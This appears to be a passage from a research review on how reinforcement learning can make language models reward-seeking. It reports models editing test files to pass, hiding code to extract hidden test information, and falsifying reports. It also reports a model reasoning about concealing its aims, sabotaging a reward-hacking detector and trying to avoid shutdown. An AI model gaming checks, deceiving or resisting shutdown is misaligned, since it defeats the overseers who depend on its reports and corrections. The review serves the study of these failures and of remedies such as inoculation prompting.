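Documents about a ruthless grader did not teach the late checkpoint to lie, since it had broken the promise about as often before the fine-tuning. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though its developers supposedly did not. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The late checkpoint's honest behaviour thus seems to have depended largely on whether it thought honesty would score well.

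Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with a loophole. Both had learned to pass the tasks by editing the test files. The table gives the average shift in the grader's favour on comprehensions, in percentage points.

| Model | Original | After learning to edit tests |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

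The documents never mentioned test files, so these models had learned more than one trick, though how much more they had learned varied widely. Redwood's impression was that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more openly.

Evidence from inside a model also supports this. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, which reports that suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. The model therefore earned some of its reward by using this representation.

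The upward trend comes from a single run, measured mostly on short programming tasks. In December 2026, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training on verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. The method needed a lot of adjustment before it gave reliable results, so this negative result may only mean that the model did not absorb the documents. The project was also small, done during a training course, but it is still a reason to treat the trend as a finding about o3's training run unless more runs show that it is a general effect of reinforcement learning.

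### Which behaviours spread

Whether reward-seeking grows in a given run should depend on how often it occurs and how well it pays. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to put this into an equation. Suppose a behaviour appears in a share $q$ of sampled outputs, with an average advantage of $\bar{A}$. Under GRPO, each batch adds

$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta\, q\, \bar{A}$$

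to the behaviour's log-weight, where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training setup. This has the same form as the exact gradient $p_i(R_i - J)$ in the three-output example, with behaviours in place of outputs. If the behaviour's reward is $g$ standard deviations above that of the alternatives, then $\bar{A} = (1-q)\,g$, and the gain is $\kappa\eta\, g\, q(1-q)$.

The factor $q$ slows the growth of rare behaviours. With the same $g$, a behaviour that starts in 0.1% of outputs takes about nine times as long to reach 50% as one that starts in 1%. The Beam developers compared predictions of this kind with the outcomes of 318 training runs. They found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning was informative but could change dramatically during training, and that adding the reward advantage improved the predictions.

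Teun van der Weij and colleagues offer a more general theory in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they checked it on several training pipelines. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model and hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

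A rough calculation with the Beam formula shows how this could happen. Suppose each environment has its own trick, which the model tries 1% of the time, and the model also tries a general strategy of pleasing the grader 0.01% of the time in every environment. Both earn the same reward. With $\kappa\eta g = 1$, a behaviour that starts with probability $q$ becomes common after roughly $1/q$ updates, so a trick needs about 100 updates in its own environment. The general strategy needs about 10,000, but updates from every environment count towards that total.

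| Environments | Total updates before the tricks take off | Total updates before the general strategy takes off |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

In 20,000 updates, the model learns ten separate tricks in the first case and the general strategy in the last. If the general strategy started out ten times rarer, the model would need ten times as many environments to learn it instead of the separate tricks. The toy model in *Physics of RL* has a similar boundary between the two outcomes, which is close to a straight line when the strategy's initial frequency and the number of environments are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

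The argument applies equally to good general strategies, such as doing what the user asked. Variety in the training environments therefore discourages narrow tricks but doesn't favour either honest work or reward-seeking. If the grader always rewards the intended behaviour, both receive the same reward and $g$ is zero. Reward-seeking has an advantage wherever the grader rewards something else. Højmark and colleagues compared stages of one run and did not vary the mix of environments, so their results, though consistent with the hypothesis, do not test it.

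### From reward hacking to wider misconduct

A trait can also spread without earning any reward. Let $T$ be how often the model shows the trait on some set of prompts. A small step along the policy gradient with learning rate $\eta$ changes it by

$$\Delta T \approx \eta\, \nabla_\theta T \cdot \nabla_\theta J$$

A trait that the reward does not target becomes more common if the parameter changes that raise the reward also strengthen that trait. Because a language model uses the same parameters for everything, training on one kind of misbehaviour could promote another that never occurred in training.

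Fine-tuning can have unintended effects even without a reward. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues used supervised training to fine-tune GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the assistant didn't mention. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selection of questions unrelated to code, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. In a control experiment, the code was the same, but the user had asked for insecure code for a security class. That model did not become misaligned, so the misalignment evidently came from what the code implied about the assistant.

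*School of Reward Hacks* (2025), by Mia Taylor and colleagues, tested whether gaming a score could have the same effect. Their dataset has over a thousand examples of an assistant exploiting a flawed scoring method, such as by stuffing a text with the keywords that a grader counts. A control dataset has honest answers to the same requests. After supervised training on the exploits, several models gamed new tasks, preferred less knowledgeable graders and, when asked to write their own reward function, wrote one that gave them high scores. GPT-4.1 also fantasised about ruling as a dictator, encouraged a user to poison her husband and tried to avoid shutdown, although nothing in the training data was harmful. Taylor and colleagues call the evidence preliminary because the models copied exploits rather than discovering them through a reward.

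A study at Anthropic came closer to real training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) began with a pretrained model and taught it ways to cheat on coding tests, either through invented documents or in the prompt. One cheat is to end the program with a success code before any test can fail. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on real coding environments from Anthropic's production training, which they chose because the cheats worked there.

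When the model learned to cheat, its scores rose sharply on every measure of misconduct. When researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning in which it planned to hide its real aims. It also cooperated with malicious actors. In a test that used the coding tool Claude Code, the researchers asked it to help build a detector for reward hacking, and it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Its detectors were on average only 65% as effective as a baseline model's.

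The model had known about the cheats from the start but misbehaved only once it used them for reward, which suggests that using them, rather than knowing about them, led to the misbehavior. Other changes at the same stage of training could explain the timing, but a later experiment with permission to cheat makes that unlikely. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, reports that reinforcement learning can also produce broad misalignment in other settings, for instance when a grader rewards a reasoning model for incorrect answers.

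There are two main explanations for the spread. In their survey, Wang and colleagues suggest that shortcuts teach the model to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, a strategy that transfers to other tasks and can lead to deception. The other explanation is that people who cheat in the pre-training text also tend to lie and harm others, so training a model to cheat may make it more like such a character in general. These explanations predict different results if developers allow the cheating.

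### Telling the model that the exploit is allowed

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour, and leaves it out afterwards. In 2025, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in all capitals, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without that instruction, the trained model answered in English, but still in capitals. Because the instruction already led the model to answer in Spanish, training put little pressure on the model to do so in general.

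Part of the reason is that the gradient pushes a sampled word's logit in proportion to one minus the word's probability. If an instruction raises the probability of a behaviour from 0.1 to 0.8, the push per unit of reward falls from 0.9 to 0.2. An instruction also changes what the behaviour implies, because a model that games a test with permission is following instructions. The security class in Betley and colleagues' experiment changed what the behaviour implied in the same way.

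MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model in the coding environments with a prompt that framed reward hacking as acceptable. By the end of training, the model still hacked in more than 99% of cases, but its misalignment on the other tests was 75% to 90% lower than without the prompt. This favours the explanation by association. If a general strategy of gaming evaluators had caused the misconduct, the prompt should not have reduced it, because the model still learned to hack.

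The method leaves the hacking in place, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants working code. It may also hide some misconduct. Højmark and colleagues call the method a partial remedy and cite Jan Dubiński and colleagues' warning in *Conditional Misalignment* (2026) that common interventions can leave misalignment that triggers in the context still bring out. A model might pass an ordinary test but misbehave when a prompt resembles those from training.

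### Fixing the reward and training again

Preventing the hack also worked in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments. It is the more natural remedy, because the model also learns to write correct code. But developers have to find the loophole first, and the earlier experiments with proxies suggest that some loopholes will remain.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, propose a way to train with an imperfect detector of reward hacks. When the detector flags an output as a hack, that output updates only a separate set of parameters, which are deleted after training. Deleting them could also prevent some hacks the detector had missed, while the rest of the model kept what it had learned about the task. The experiments covered only small models and simple detectors.

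Safety training gave mixed results on models that were already misaligned. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained their misaligned model on human preferences with ordinary chat prompts. It then behaved well in chat-like tests but continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent with tools. Using a wider variety of safety prompts removed much of this misbehaviour. Miles Wang and colleagues were more optimistic because a few hundred benign examples restored good behaviour in their models, but their result may not carry over to agents.

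Reward-seeking could make later training even less reliable. If a model follows its beliefs about the grader, safety training may teach it only that graders now reward safe answers. Højmark and colleagues point to an earlier study of o3 by Bronson Schoen and colleagues, in which training against deception generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. The late checkpoint's results on promises illustrate the risk. One belief about the grader cut its rate of broken promises from 87% to 9%, and another could presumably raise it again.

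### Do the experiments invite the result?

The main objection to this research is that researchers often set up the misbehaviour they then find. Taylor and colleagues showed their models a thousand exploits. MacDiarmid and colleagues described the cheats in advance and chose environments where they would work. Çağatan and Zhao did not tell their models the goal of the game and then counted failures to pursue it. A model might reasonably infer from such a setup that people want it to cheat.

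The reply is strong for simple tricks. The models in the four loophole games were not told to look for exploits, and released models find them too. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests.

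The objection also has limited force against the o3 results. The invented documents pushed the model towards certain beliefs, but every checkpoint got the same documents, so they cannot explain why later checkpoints followed the grader more. Many of the preferences concerned quotation marks and loops, so following them would not mean playing along with anything wicked.

The objection that the model learned the cheats from documents the researchers supplied carries more weight against the evidence for wider misconduct. MacDiarmid and colleagues can answer that descriptions of these cheats are already on the web, and that their documents only saved the model the time it would have needed to find the cheats by sampling. That is plausible for large models in long training runs, but telling the model it was allowed to cheat removed most of the misconduct. Small differences in how a model interprets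 its situation therefore clearly matter, and the documents may have influenced that interpretation. The 12% rate of sabotage applies to a model that knew the cheats beforehand and trained where they were sure to earn reward, so it is a poor estimate of what an ordinary training run would produce.
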